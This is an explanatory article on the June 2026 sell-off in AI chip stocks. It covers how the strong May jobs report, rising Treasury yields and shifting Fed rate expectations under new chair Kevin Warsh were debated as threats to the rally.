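# Interest rates and the Federal Reserve as a threat to the AI stock rally of June 2026

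## What happened to AI stocks and interest rates in early June 2026?

On Friday 5 June 2026, shares in the companies that build and supply artificial intelligence had their worst day in more than a year. That morning the US government reported that employers had added about twice as many jobs in May as economists expected. Strong hiring made it more likely that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would raise interest rates. Some commentators, including the Reuters columnist Jamie McGeever in *The AI rally may have finally met its match*, concluded that higher rates could end the AI stock boom. But the shares had risen very fast that spring, and they had started to fall a day before the jobs figures came out.

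### The Federal Reserve, the policy rate and Treasury yields

Congress has given the Federal Reserve (the Fed) two main goals: high employment and stable prices, which the Fed takes to mean inflation of 2% a year. Its chief tool is the federal funds rate, also called the policy rate, at which banks lend to one another overnight. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets a target range for this rate. In early June 2026, the range was 3.50% to 3.75%. The committee tends to raise the rate when inflation is high, so that borrowing costs more and people and companies spend less, and to cut it when jobs are disappearing. It usually moves the rate in steps of a quarter of a percentage point, or 25 basis points.

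A Treasury yield is the annual return investors get for holding US government debt, and it is set by trading in the bond market. A bond that pays $45 a year and sells for $1,000 yields 4.5%. If the price falls to $990, a new buyer gets the same $45 for less money, so the yield rises. Two-year yields stay close to what traders expect the Fed's policy rate to be over the next two years. Ten-year yields depend on expectations for the whole decade and on other factors, such as how much the government borrows. Yields can therefore jump on a day when the Fed does nothing, as they did on 5 June.

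Traders also bet directly on the policy rate through futures contracts. If these contracts imply a rate 15 basis points higher by December, one can read that as a 60% chance of a single rise, because the Fed moves in steps of 25. Once the contracts imply the full 25, traders call the rise "priced in", meaning that share and bond prices already reflect it and in principle only a surprise should move them further.

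### The rally before June

Chipmakers led the AI rally, which ran from March to early June. Nvidia was the most valuable, and AMD was a smaller rival. Broadcom and Marvell design custom chips for large customers. Micron in the United States and Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix in South Korea make memory chips. The chipmakers' biggest customers are the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. These companies fill data centers with the chips, and investors expected them to profit from AI too.

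Four stock indexes recur in accounts of that week. The S&P 500 covers about 500 large US companies and weights them by market value, so a few giants can move the whole index. The Nasdaq Composite is weighted heavily toward technology companies. The Dow Jones Industrial Average holds 30 big, established companies, and technology makes up less of it. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (SOX) contains only chip companies.

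By the end of May all of them had done well, although a US war with Iran had driven up oil prices and inflation. Newsday (2026) reported on 29 May that the S&P 500 had closed its ninth straight winning week, its longest run since 2023, driven largely by big technology stocks. The SOX had done far better, rising 81% since the start of the year and heading for its best year since 1999, according to Wealth Professional's *Wall Street notches its longest winning streak since 2023* (2026). The S&P 500 cost about 21 times the profits that analysts expected over the following year, against a 30-year average of 17.

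Real profits supported the rally. Chip factories are expensive and take years to build, so the supply of memory chips cannot grow quickly. When AI companies all wanted more of them at once, prices and memory makers' earnings shot up. Some of the buying was harder to defend. Marvell's shares rose 32.5% in one day in early June after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, suggested at a conference that Marvell could be the next trillion-dollar company. Associated Press reporter Stan Choe (2026) noted in *Wall Street holds steadier as AI stocks recover* that critics took such jumps as a sign of overheating. Marvell and Micron had each more than tripled since January.

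### Broadcom's forecast

After the market closed on Wednesday 3 June, Broadcom reported record revenue of $22.2 billion for the quarter that ended in early May, up 48% from a year earlier. Its AI chip sales had grown 143%, to $10.8 billion, and it forecast that they would rise by nearly half, to $16.0 billion, in the next quarter.

John Towfighi (2026), in *Nasdaq, S&P 500 suffer worst day of year as AI stocks tumble*, described Broadcom's forecast for chip revenue as weaker than expected. Axios (2026) reported that the company had kept its outlook of $100 billion in AI chip revenue for its 2027 financial year, and that shareholders had wanted a bigger number. Broadcom sells to so much of the AI industry that investors use its forecasts to judge how much other AI companies will grow. Its shares fell 12.6% on Thursday, and other AI chip stocks also fell.

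The first part of the AI sell-off took place while interest rates were falling. Oil prices and Treasury yields both dropped on Thursday, June 4, while banks and small companies rallied and the Dow gained 1.7% to reach a record, according to the Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 6/4/2026* (2026).

### The jobs report and Friday's fall

The Labor Department published its monthly employment report on Friday morning. Employers added 172,000 jobs in May, while economists polled by the data company LSEG had predicted 85,000, according to Fox Business' *US economy added 172,000 jobs in May, beating expectations* (2026). The department also raised its figure for March from 185,000 to 214,000 and its figure for April from 115,000 to 179,000, adding 93,000 jobs in total. The April revision may have mattered as much as the May figure because it turned what had looked like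 a soft month into a strong one. Unemployment stayed at 4.3%.

The May jobs report was a problem for shares because of how the Fed was likely to respond, even though higher employment should raise spending and profits. Inflation had exceeded the Fed's target for five years. As long as hiring looked shaky, the Fed had a reason to cut rates or at least leave them alone, because a rise might put people out of work. The report weakened that reason considerably, though some economists still thought a rise unlikely because wages were not accelerating. Higher rates weigh most on companies whose profits lie far in the future, as many AI companies' do, because money due in ten years is worth less today when safe bonds pay more.

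Bond traders reacted to the jobs report at once. The ten-year Treasury yield rose 5.5 basis points over the day to 4.532%, according to Jason Ma's *Tech stocks lead market bloodbath* (2026). The two-year yield, which follows the Fed more closely, rose more, from 4.04% just before the report to 4.16% after it, according to Troise and Veiga's *Markets have worst day since October as tech stocks lead the way* (2026). For weeks yields had risen and fallen with the price of oil, which affects inflation. On Friday yields rose even though oil fell about 2%, which is good evidence that the jobs figures drove the increase.

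Estimates of the chance of a Fed rate rise varied. Towfighi put the odds of a rise in December at 43%, up from 26% a month earlier. Troise and Veiga put the chance of higher rates by the end of the year at more than 60%, and McGeever wrote that a quarter-point rise by December was almost fully priced in. None of them saw much chance of a cut.

The S&P 500 then fell 2.6%, its worst day since October, and the Dow fell about 1.4%. The Nasdaq fell 4.2%, its biggest drop since President Trump's tariff announcements of April 2025. The SOX fell 10.3%. Reuters' *Chip slump erases $1.3 trillion in stock market value* (2026) reported that this was the index's steepest decline since the start of the pandemic in March 2020, and McGeever ranked it as the fourth-largest since the index began in 1994. He put the total loss in US shares at about $2 trillion, of which chip stocks accounted for about $1.3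 trillion.

On Friday, Nvidia fell 6.2%, AMD almost 11%, Micron 13.3% and Marvell 17%. Broadcom lost another 7.9%, bringing its two-day loss to almost 20%. Meta dropped 5.5% after a report that it might sell new shares to pay for AI data centers. Troise and Veiga noted that almost as many S&P 500 stocks rose as fell. The index sank because the companies that fell hardest were among its largest.

The SOX's 10% fall in one day was large, but it followed a steep rise. The index had set a record on Wednesday, and after losing 12% over the next two sessions it was still up 73% for the year. Those figures imply that $100 invested in the index at the start of January was worth roughly $197 on Wednesday evening and $173 on Friday evening. The same investment was worth about $181 around the end of May, so the crash erased perhaps two weeks of gains. The SOX still rose 87.8% from April to June, the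 best quarter in its history, according to Axios' *Semiconductor stocks just had their best quarter ever* (2026).

### Monday in Seoul and New York

Asian markets had closed for the weekend before Wall Street opened on Friday, so Monday 8 June was their first chance to respond. South Korea's main index, the Kospi, fell the most. Three minutes after the opening it was down more than 8%, which triggered a circuit breaker, an automatic 20-minute halt to all trading. Jun Ji-hye of the Korea Times reported that it was the third such halt of the year and the ninth ever (Jun (2026), in *KOSPI plunges 8% on concerns over end of chip earnings cycle*). The index ended the day 8.3% lower.

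Korea was so exposed because its index depended heavily on two companies. Samsung Electronics fell 10.2% and SK Hynix 7.7%, and together they made up over half of the Kospi's value, according to Business Recorder's *South Korea's KOSPI craters over 8% as Fed fears spark tech rout* (2026). The Kospi was still up 78% for the year. Japan's Nikkei lost 3.8% the same day.

Investors were more optimistic by the time New York opened on Monday. Micron rose 9.9%, and Marvell rose 9.6%, partly on news that it would join the S&P 500. Eva Roytburg (2026) reported in *The AI trade's worst day in a year became a buying opportunity* that many on Wall Street now saw Friday's fall as a welcome pause in a rally that had run too fast. But the Nasdaq recovered only 220 of the 1,122 points it had lost on Friday, about a fifth. AI stocks fell again on Tuesday, and the S&P 500 swung from a gain of 1% to a loss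 of 2.3% before ending near where it had begun, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 6/9/2026* (2026).

| Index | Thu 4 June | Fri 5 June | Mon 8 June | Tue 9 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | +0.4% | −2.6% | +0.3% | −0.3% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −0.1% | −4.2% | +0.9% | −1.0% |
| Dow Jones | +1.7% | −1.4% | −0.2% | +0.2% |

Treasury yields barely moved on either day. The ten-year yield rose one basis point on Monday, when chip stocks rebounded, and slipped on Tuesday, when chip stocks fell.

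### Explanations at the time

Market reporters have to explain the day's trading by the evening, and on 5 June they had several possible causes to choose from. Reuters led its story on chip stocks with Broadcom and mentioned interest rates further down, while other accounts put the jobs report first. The Meta story hurt technology shares in the afternoon. Hopes of a quick end to the war with Iran were also fading. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, was about to sell shares to the public at a valuation of $1.75 trillion, which some investors saw as another sign of excess.

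The jobs report alone probably doesn't explain the losses. Chip stocks were already falling on Thursday, and the Kospi lost 5.5% on Friday in a session that ended about six hours before the Labor Department published its figures. But the heaviest losses in New York came after the report, and gold and bitcoin, which have little to do with Broadcom, also fell that day. Neither pays any income, so both look less attractive when bonds pay more.

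Professional investors split along similar lines. Ryan Detrick, chief market strategist at the Carson Group, told Reuters that the jobs report had put the Fed "in a tough spot" and that investors had responded by selling the year's biggest winners. In the same article, The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower as chips slide* (2026), Ohsung Kwon of Wells Fargo attributed the fall to positioning, saying that too many people already owned chip stocks and that the sector was "way overbought." Han Ji-young, an analyst at Kiwoom Securities in Seoul, cited both factors, saying that the jobs surprise had pushed up bond yields and given an overheated market "an excuse for correction."

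## Who argued that the Fed could end the AI boom, and who disagreed?

Jamie McGeever argued most directly that the Fed could end the AI boom, in a column for Reuters after the fall of 5 June. The Jakarta Post republished it online on 9 June as *The AI rally may have finally met its match in the Fed*. Strategists at Bank of America and Barclays shared his worry about interest rates, as did most of the fund managers Bloomberg interviewed in May. Opponents at Morgan Stanley, Citi, Merrill and elsewhere mostly cited figures on profits and chip demand. The two sides were often addressing different questions, because a company's profits can keep growing while its shares fall.

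### McGeever's argument

McGeever started from the idea that a boom ends only when something stops it, however long it has lasted. He drew on the economist Rudi Dornbusch, who blamed the Fed for ending economic expansions. McGeever suggested that this time Wall Street would suffer most.

He then argued that the market was "priced for perfection", meaning that buyers had already paid for a future in which almost everything went well. At such prices, even a modest disappointment can cause a large fall.

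McGeever acknowledged that bubbles seldom burst for a single reason, but he ranked the cost of borrowing among the most powerful triggers. He didn't explain why, though others offered two reasons at the time: higher rates make distant profits worth less today, and they make it more expensive to borrow for new data centers.

Finally, McGeever argued that borrowing was about to become more expensive. Traders had almost priced in a quarter-point rise by December, whereas before the Iran war they had expected nearly three cuts, so the expected policy rate had risen by almost a percentage point. Hiring was solid, inflation was high and credit was still easy to get, so McGeever saw little to stop rates from going up.

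McGeever's argument is weakened by the fact that AI shares rose sharply during much of that same shift. The ten-year Treasury yield was about 4.0% when the war began at the end of February and above 4.5% by mid-May. Between 30 March and mid-May, the Nasdaq 100, an index of the largest companies on the Nasdaq exchange, gained 29%. A defender of McGeever could reply that higher rates hurt shares only after a delay or above a certain level, and several investors did name a level. McGeever gave neither a level nor a date and wrote only that the rally "may" have met its match, so it is hard to say what would have proved him wrong.

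### His evidence of excess

McGeever spent much of the column on signs that the market had become fragile, including capital expenditure (capex). Reuters' *Private infra, real estate capital to play larger financing role* (2026) reported that Goldman Sachs had just raised its forecast of capex by the four largest hyperscalers to $5.3 trillion for fiscal years 2025 to 2030. The bank had forecast $4.5 trillion before the first-quarter earnings season. McGeever asked whether so much spending could earn a decent return.

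The same forecast can also support the opposite view, because the hyperscalers' capex is other companies' revenue. An extra $0.8 trillion of spending would mean more sales for Nvidia, Broadcom and Micron, at least until the spending stops. The hyperscalers' shareholders bear more of the risk that the data centers never pay for themselves.

McGeever also pointed to the planned stock market listings of SpaceX and the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, which investors expected to be worth just under $4 trillion together. Their revenues were small by comparison. SpaceX had sales of less than $20 billion in 2025, OpenAI was taking in little more than $20 billion a year, and Anthropic had brought in less than $5 billion in the first quarter. SpaceX's planned valuation of $1.75 trillion was nearly 90 times its annual sales, while the S&P 500 traded at about 21 times expected profits, which are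 only a fraction of sales.

Big listings can also drag down other shares, since investors may sell what they own to pay for the new ones. Alex Altmann, who heads equity tactical strategies at Barclays, was not very alarmed. He expected the total supply of shares to shrink by more than $200 billion in 2026, even with over $400 billion of new listings, because US companies buy back so many of their own shares. He did worry that several huge listings might arrive close together.

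McGeever cited Marvell's 33% jump in a single day, after Jensen Huang's remark about a trillion-dollar valuation, as an example of people buying because they feared missing out.

McGeever's broadest measure came from Citi, whose strategists keep a "bear market checklist" of 18 signs that share prices may be heading for a long and deep fall. The signs include valuations, earnings forecasts, capital spending, investor sentiment and the flow of money into funds. In early June, the number of active warnings was 10 for the world as a whole and 11.5 for the United States. McGeever reported that the global reading was the worst since the 2008 financial crisis.

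Citi itself kept a positive view of stocks because June's global count of red flags was lower than the 17.5 reached before the crash of 2000 and the 13 before that of 2008, figures reported by Oninvest, a financial news site. Its strategists added that the count has tended to climb faster once it reaches double figures, and that a further increase would be a reason to stop buying after each fall. Two crashes are limited evidence for judging what count should cause alarm. Even so, the count had risen, an unwelcome change from the eight red flags that The Irish Times' *Stocktake* had reported at an earlier reading.

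These signs support the claim that AI shares could fall a long way, but they give little reason to think the Fed would cause the fall.

### Others who feared interest rates

Michael Hartnett, a strategist at Bank of America, had been worrying about bonds for longer. Bloomberg (2026) reported that he called a 5% yield on 30-year Treasury bonds "the Maginot line", after the French border fortifications of the 1930s, and that the yield had crossed it by mid-May. He also told clients that early June would be a good time to sell some shares, according to ThinkAdvisor's *BofA's Hartnett Says Stock Market Ripe for Profit Taking in June* (2026). Chip stocks slumped on 4 and 5 June, so his advice proved right in the short term.

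On 10 June the government reported that consumer prices had risen 4.2% in the year to May. Bank of America compared the situation with 1994, when investors had to adjust quickly to a more aggressive Fed, and warned that inflation could pass 5% by the November elections, according to the Miami Herald's *Bank of America warns stock market faces risks seen in 1994*. Prices had risen by about 0.5% a month for six months, a pace that would bring inflation to roughly 6% if it lasted a full year.

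Dong Jing (董静) described Hartnett's mid-June note in more detail for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Hartnett found that over the past century the S&P 500 lost an average of 4% over the three months after inflation passed 4%, and 7% over six months. He argued that booms end when bonds make capital punishingly expensive, the leading shares falter, or voters demand a change. He advised clients to keep selling until the FOMC meeting of 29 July, when he expected Kevin Warsh, the new Fed chair, to turn tougher on inflation.

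Falls of 4% or 7% are far too small to count as the end of a boom, and the SOX had just lost more than that in a day. Hartnett's other evidence was also modest, since the Bank of America sell signal he cited has been right only about 60% of the time since 2002. In mid-June the bank's own economists still expected the Fed to leave rates unchanged for the rest of the year. On 22 June they changed their forecast to three quarter-point rises (Fortune, 2026).

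Altmann, at Barclays, had stayed optimistic through two earlier scares, in September 2025 and March 2026, so his change of mind in late May carried some weight. His main reason was the real yield, which is a bond's yield minus expected inflation. He found enthusiasm among small investors as high as in 2021, and higher on some measures. But in 2021 real yields were deeply negative, so safe bonds were losing purchasing power and even expensive shares looked tolerable. In June 2026 real yields were positive, so investors could get a return above expected inflation from safe bonds.

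Altmann expected the S&P 500 to fall by a total of 6% to 7% and thought on 8 June that perhaps half of this had already happened. He said he wasn't turning against US shares for the long run. He also said that, in data going back to the 1930s, the index has tended to do badly in the first three months of a new Fed chair's term, but only about a dozen people have taken that job since 1930, which is too few to establish a reliable pattern.

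He was also concerned about the enormous growth of leveraged funds, which promise investors a multiple of a share's daily return. For example, a fund that has $100 of investors' money and promises double Marvell's daily return holds $200 of exposure to the stock. If Marvell falls 10%, the fund loses $20, leaving $80 of investors' money and $180 of exposure. It must then sell $20 of exposure to get back to double. These funds therefore sell after a fall and buy after a rise, which makes both moves larger. A market full of them can drop sharply on a small piece of bad news, even if the news has nothing to do with interest rates.

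Altmann's colleague Venu Krishna, the head of US equity strategy at Barclays, told Eva Roytburg that markets were in "the warning zone" with the ten-year yield at 4.54%, and that 5% was the clearer threshold (Roytburg (2026), in *Trump stunned as stocks fall on great jobs report*). Krishna did not expect the AI trade to end. He thought higher rates would hurt companies whose value rests mostly on future profits, but that the hyperscalers, which were already making large profits and were cheaper relative to those profits than in January, would be "a huge buying opportunity" if they fell further.

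Bloomberg gathered the widest sample of opinion, interviewing 32 investment managers in the United States, Europe and Asia in May. Most said a 30-year yield that stayed above 5% could break the rally, according to Gulf Times' *Bond selloff threatens to knock AI stock frenzy off course*. Yet 80% of the managers expected shares to beat other investments over the next three to six months, and about half named giant technology and AI stocks as their top choice. The risk they most often said the market was underestimating was excessive optimism about company earnings, ahead of rate rises and stagflation, the combination of high inflation and weak growth.

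A round number like 5% can matter if enough investors plan to sell when the yield reaches it, even though a rise from 4.9% to 5.1% makes no special difference to a company's finances. The managers' test was stricter than Hartnett's because the yield had to stay above 5%. The yield was above 5% in mid-May and crossed that level again on 5 June, so it must have dropped back in between. AI shares reached new records between those dates.

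Some prominent pessimists barely mentioned the Fed. Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management, calculated that since 1985 analysts had predicted average earnings growth of 13% a year, while actual growth was about 7%. Their long-term forecast was now 20.2%, above the 18.6% of 2000. James Covello of Goldman Sachs complained that the returns on AI spending had become more distant over the previous two years. *Yet another way in which 2026 is looking like 1999* (Lichtenberg, 2026) collected these warnings, most of which dated from the days before the crash. If Lamont or Covello is right, the boom could end for reasons unrelated to interest rates.

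### The replies

Mike Wilson, chief equity strategist at Morgan Stanley, called the fall of 5 June "a healthy reset". He kept his target of 8,000 for the S&P 500, about 7% above its level on the following Monday. Roytburg reported that Chris Larkin of E*Trade, which Morgan Stanley owns, agreed that the market had been due for a pause after nine winning weeks but thought it might now react more strongly to bad news.

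Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told investors that the fall was a chance to buy because demand for AI chips kept exceeding supply. In March he had projected $1 trillion in combined sales through 2027 for Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, double an earlier forecast. He had an interest in saying so, but he also knew Nvidia's orders better than any columnist. However, he did not address part of McGeever's argument. Even if Nvidia sells every chip that Huang expected, investors may pay less for its profits when safe bonds yield more.

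Profits were the optimists' best evidence. Merrill's *Capital Market Outlook* (2026) reported that earnings per share at S&P 500 companies rose 28.4% in the first quarter from a year earlier, the fastest growth since late 2021. Growth that fast can outweigh a moderate rise in rates. If a company's profits rise 28% and investors pay 10% less for each dollar of profit, its shares still gain about 15%. But buyers then expect profits to keep growing as fast, and the fund managers in Bloomberg's survey named those expectations as their greatest fear.

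Four days before the jobs report, strategists at Bank of America's Merrill also responded directly to the argument about interest rates, saying that the reason yields rise matters more than the rise itself. When yields rise because investors expect faster growth, expected profits rise too, and shares can keep climbing. Runaway inflation or much tighter Fed policy can also push yields up, but without that offsetting rise in expected profits. The strategists judged that the increase since February was mostly benign, because long-term inflation expectations had stayed steady and companies could still borrow at rates only slightly above the government's.

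The jobs report was a difficult case for this view because it was good news about growth, yet AI shares fell. Merrill could answer that traders read it as news about the Fed, which would put it in the harmful category. But that would mean a benign increase can become harmful in a single morning, which makes the distinction less reassuring.

On 15 June Merrill addressed the comparison with the dot-com bubble. Kirsten Cabacungan, one of its strategists, described AI as a structural shift in technology that would unfold over many years. She cited figures from the firm Strategas Research on how far share returns had run ahead of earnings:

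| Period | Growth in S&P 500 earnings | Total return on the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 to 1999 | 67% | 220% |
| Five years to May 2026 | 79% | 85% |

In the late 1990s, then, the price investors paid for each dollar of earnings almost doubled, while in the recent period it barely changed. This is a good argument about the S&P 500 but a weaker one about chipmakers, since the SOX had risen much faster than the S&P 500 and cost more than 25 times expected earnings in May, against an average of 19 over the previous decade. The recent period also starts around 2021, the exuberant year Altmann used as his benchmark, so shares were not cheap when it began. Cabacungan conceded that the optimistic case could suffer if the Fed had to raise rates to fight inflation.

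Citi supplied arguments to both sides. McGeever used its checklist as a warning, but Scott Chronert, the bank's head of US equity strategy, explained in a podcast recorded on 8 June why he had raised his S&P 500 target (Citi (2026)). He split the index into a half tied to AI, which depends on capex plans that run to the end of the decade, and a half that contains most banks, health care companies and consumer businesses. In his view, the AI half responds less to interest rates and oil prices. But he also described investors as euphoric and expected some short-term falls. That summer BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, made the related point that the companies behind AI capex are far less sensitive to small changes in interest rates than ordinary borrowers are.

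Chronert's division of the market fits the companies' spending plans better than their share prices. On 5 June, the AI half fell much further than the rest.

Two of Chronert's colleagues, Dirk Willer and Adam Pickett, questioned whether rates would rise. In Citi's *Markets Edition* (2026) of 16 June, they blamed the recent falls mainly on investors cutting back crowded bets, and noted that the rate rises implied by market prices have been an unreliable guide to what the Fed does.

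### The claims that need testing

McGeever's conclusion depends on several claims, and many people accepted one while rejecting another. The Fed could end the boom only if rates rose and the increase seriously damaged either share prices directly or the spending that produces AI companies' profits. History can help show how serious that damage tends to be.

1. Interest rates would rise. In early June this was a bet by futures traders. Willer and Pickett distrusted such bets, and Bank of America's economists did not yet agree with this one.
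2. Higher rates lower the value of AI shares. Hardly anyone denied that they do so to some extent. The disagreement was over how much, and whether growing profits would make up for it.
3. Higher rates choke investment in data centers. This depends on how much of the money the builders have to borrow, and on whether a slightly higher interest bill would change their plans.
4. Fed rate rises have ended booms before. Bank of America found that the S&P 500 usually gained during past tightening cycles and peaked six to 12 months after the first rise, Fortune reported in July. But the index was now more expensive than before any earlier cycle except the one that began in 1999.

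## Why did investors stop expecting rate cuts and start expecting a rise?

At the start of 2026, investors were debating how many times the Fed would cut rates that year. By the evening of 17 June, futures prices implied a rise by October. In between, a war helped push US consumer price inflation from 2.4% to 4.2%, and hiring recovered, so the Fed had more reason to raise rates and less reason to cut them. The Fed kept its policy rate at 3.50% to 3.75% throughout.

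### From two cuts to one rise

The Fed had cut rates six times since September 2024, and traders expected more cuts. In January futures implied one or two quarter-point cuts during 2026, according to the Federal Reserve. Newsquawk's *PREVIEW* (2026) reported that by mid-February traders had priced in 59 basis points of cuts, with the first due by July. McGeever wrote in a Reuters column of 13 May that traders had expected about 50 basis points of cuts, or two cuts, before the war, but his June column put the number at nearly three. The lower figure fits the February prices better. He attributed the optimism partly to Warsh, Trump's nominee to lead the Fed, whom traders expected to favor lower rates.

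The war with Iran began on 28 February, and at first it was unclear whether it would lead the Fed to raise or cut rates. Expensive oil raises inflation, but it also leaves people with less to spend on everything else. When a report on 6 March showed that the economy had lost jobs in February, traders raised the odds of a cut by June from 35% to about 49%, Ann Saphir of Reuters reported.

Those hopes soon faded. The Atlanta Fed's estimate of the odds of a cut within three months, which is based on market prices, fell from about 60% in early February to about 16% by 19 March, according to Jake Angelo (2026). At the end of March, the odds of a rise by December reached 52%, passing 50% for the first time, according to Wealth Professional's *Traders quietly bet the Fed’s next surprise won’t be a cut*.

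A cease-fire in the first half of April calmed traders, and by the end of the month they expected little change in rates that year. They then learned that producer prices had jumped 1.4% in April alone, and on 15 May the odds of a rate rise by December reached 56%. Piero Cingari (2026), in *The Bond Market Just Fired A Warning Shot At The AI Rally*, presented this as the day the question changed from whether rates would be cut to whether they would rise, though the odds of a rise had already passed 50% in March.

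By Monday 8 June, the rate that futures implied for December was 13.5 basis points higher than just before the jobs report of 5 June. About 4 basis points of that rise came overnight, when Israel and Iran exchanged missile attacks and oil prices jumped. Traders now expected the rate to end the year about 30 basis points above the current rate, according to MNI's *US Rates Near Hawkish Extremes As Crude Rally Adds To NFP Impulse*. Just over three months earlier, they had expected it to end the year about 50 basis points below the current rate.

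### How futures prices become odds

The price of a federal funds future is 100 minus the average policy rate that traders expect in a given month, so a price of 96.94 implies a rate of 3.06%. CME Group, the exchange that lists these futures, uses a tool called FedWatch to turn the prices into odds of a rate change. CME explains the method with an example from September 2022.

The Fed was due to meet on 21 September that year and had no meeting in October, so the October contract, at 3.06%, showed the rate traders expected after the September meeting. The September contract implied an average of 2.5525% for the month, which covered 21 days at the old rate and nine at the new one. Solving for the old rate gives 2.335%. Traders therefore expected a rise of 0.725 percentage points, or 2.9 steps of a quarter point. FedWatch converts that to a 90% chance of three steps and a 10% chance of two.

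For a date several meetings away, the tool multiplies the odds for each meeting along the branches of a tree. This helps explain why some reports in early June put the chance of a rise at 60% to 70% while others called a rise almost fully priced in. On 8 June MNI's figures implied rises totaling 0.5 basis points by the June meeting, 5 by July, 13 by September, 18.5 by October and 30 by December. Dividing each meeting's increase by 25 basis points, the size of one full rise, gives chances of 2%, 18%, 32%, 22% and 46%. The chance of no rise at any meeting was then 0.98 × 0.82 × 0.68 × 0.78 × 0.54, or 23%, which leaves a 77% chance of at least one. The average outcome was still 30 basis points, more than one full rise, because it included cases in which the Fed raised rates two or three times.

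This calculation treats the meetings as independent. In practice, a committee that has raised rates once is more likely to raise them again, so the same prices imply a lower chance of at least one rise.

Futures prices also include a premium, because some investors pay extra for protection against higher rates. Roberto Perli, who manages the Fed's market operations, told the June meeting that such premiums had probably lifted the expected path of rates. In a New York Fed survey of market participants before that meeting, the typical respondent thought the most likely outcome was no change until early 2027, followed by a cut.

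The survey and the futures prices can both be right. Suppose investors see a 55% chance of no change, a 30% chance of one quarter-point rise and a 15% chance of two. No change is the most likely outcome, but futures prices reflect the average outcome, which is a rise of 15 basis points. The prices in early June are therefore better evidence that traders saw a serious risk of a rise than that they all expected one.

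### Oil, and five years of high inflation

The war effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, off Iran's southern coast, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil and gas. Brent crude, the international benchmark, rose from roughly $70 a barrel before the fighting to $112.57 in late March. Haver Analytics' *May CPI* (2026) put consumer price inflation at 2.4% in January and February. In May it reached 4.2%, the highest since April 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

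Most of that increase came from energy. Gasoline cost 40.5% more than a year earlier, according to Wealth Professional's *US inflation climbs, rattling markets* (2026). Consumer prices excluding food and energy rose only 2.9%, and Haver found little sign that higher fuel costs were raising other prices.

Raising interest rates doesn't produce more oil, so central banks often ignore a jump in energy prices that they expect to pass. The Fed found this harder in 2026 because inflation had been above its 2% target since early 2021. In March, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026), some officials worried that after living with high inflation for so long, people would come to expect it. Workers would then ask for bigger raises and companies would set higher prices, which could turn a temporary shock into lasting inflation.

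Prices were also rising for reasons other than oil. The Fed sets its inflation target using the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which covers a wider range of spending than the consumer price index. Excluding food and energy, PCE inflation was already 3.1% in January, before the war, and reached 3.4% in May. The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) attributed the higher prices partly to tariffs and demand for AI equipment, as well as to energy.

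Higher inflation also made the existing policy rate less restrictive, so the Fed could have loosened policy without cutting rates. In January the rate was about 3.6%, or about 0.8 points above PCE inflation of 2.8%. By May, PCE inflation had risen to 4.1%, which left the rate about half a point below inflation. This comparison exaggerates the change, since borrowers care about future inflation and most forecasters expected inflation to fall.

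Unemployment was 4.3% in May, down from 4.4% in February. In March the vast majority of Fed officials had thought the labor market was more likely to fall short of expectations than to exceed them. Stronger hiring that spring eased this worry, which had been the main argument for a cut.

### Why long-term yields rose as well

The FOMC sets the policy rate, but investors set long-term Treasury yields. The ten-year yield was 3.97% before the war and about half a percentage point higher by mid-June. This yield is the sum of the average policy rate that investors expect over the ten years and a term premium, which is the extra return they demand for holding a long-term bond instead of a series of short-term ones.

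A brief period of higher policy rates would not explain a half-point increase. If investors expected the policy rate to be 0.8 points higher than they did before the war, but only for two years, the expected ten-year average would rise by 0.16 points. The rest would have to come from higher expected rates in later years or a larger term premium.

According to the minutes of the Federal Reserve's April meeting, staff estimated that expected inflation explained much of the rise in two-year yields since the war began. It contributed much less to the rise in ten-year yields, and risk premiums had also increased. By June, however, strong economic data had led investors to expect a higher policy rate, which raised inflation-adjusted yields, especially on shorter-term bonds. Expectations about Fed policy therefore explained rising yields better in June than in March.

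Government borrowing affects the term premium because investors have to buy all the bonds the Treasury sells. On 13 May the 30-year yield rose above 5% after a $25 billion auction drew weak demand, Cingari reported. Perli noted in June that ownership of Treasury debt had been shifting for several years from official holders, who care little about price, to private investors, who care more about it. Private investors are likely to demand a higher yield when they have to buy more bonds.

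It is unclear how much government borrowing added to long-term yields in the spring of 2026. The government was already borrowing heavily before the war, so its debt may better explain why those yields were high than why they rose after February. But because of that debt, long-term borrowing could become more expensive even if the Fed left its own rate alone.

### Kevin Warsh's first meeting

Fed officials changed their views more slowly than traders did. Howard Schneider (2026) reported in *Fed minutes show growing openness to rate hikes at March meeting* that some officials wanted the committee's March statement to acknowledge that the next move might be a rise. The statement instead mentioned "additional adjustments" to the policy rate. Because the latest adjustments had all been cuts, readers took the phrase as a hint of more cuts.

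At the April meeting, the presidents of three regional Fed banks, Beth Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan, voted against the statement because of that hint. Fed governor Stephen Miran also dissented, but he wanted an immediate cut. A majority of officials said a rise would probably become appropriate if inflation stayed persistently above 2%.

Warsh led his first meeting on 16 and 17 June, and all 12 voting members agreed to leave the rate unchanged. The biggest change was in the committee's statement, which investingLive (2026) printed next to April's. Excluding the list of votes, the statement shrank from about 245 words to about 115. It dropped the phrase about additional adjustments and ended with a promise: "The Committee will deliver price stability."

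Warsh had long disliked forward guidance, the practice of hinting at future rate decisions. He explained why in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference* (2026). He considers market prices among the most useful information a central bank has, but only if traders form their own opinions about the economy instead of repeating what the Fed has told them.

When a reporter asked whether less guidance would make markets more volatile, Warsh replied that markets work best when they respond to economic data. He may be right, but traders who get fewer hints from the Fed have to infer more from each report, so a surprise like the one on 5 June could move prices further.

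Warsh also announced five task forces to study the Fed's communications, bond holdings, data, and approach to inflation, and the effects of new technology on productivity and jobs. He expected most to finish by the end of the year.

### Eighteen dots

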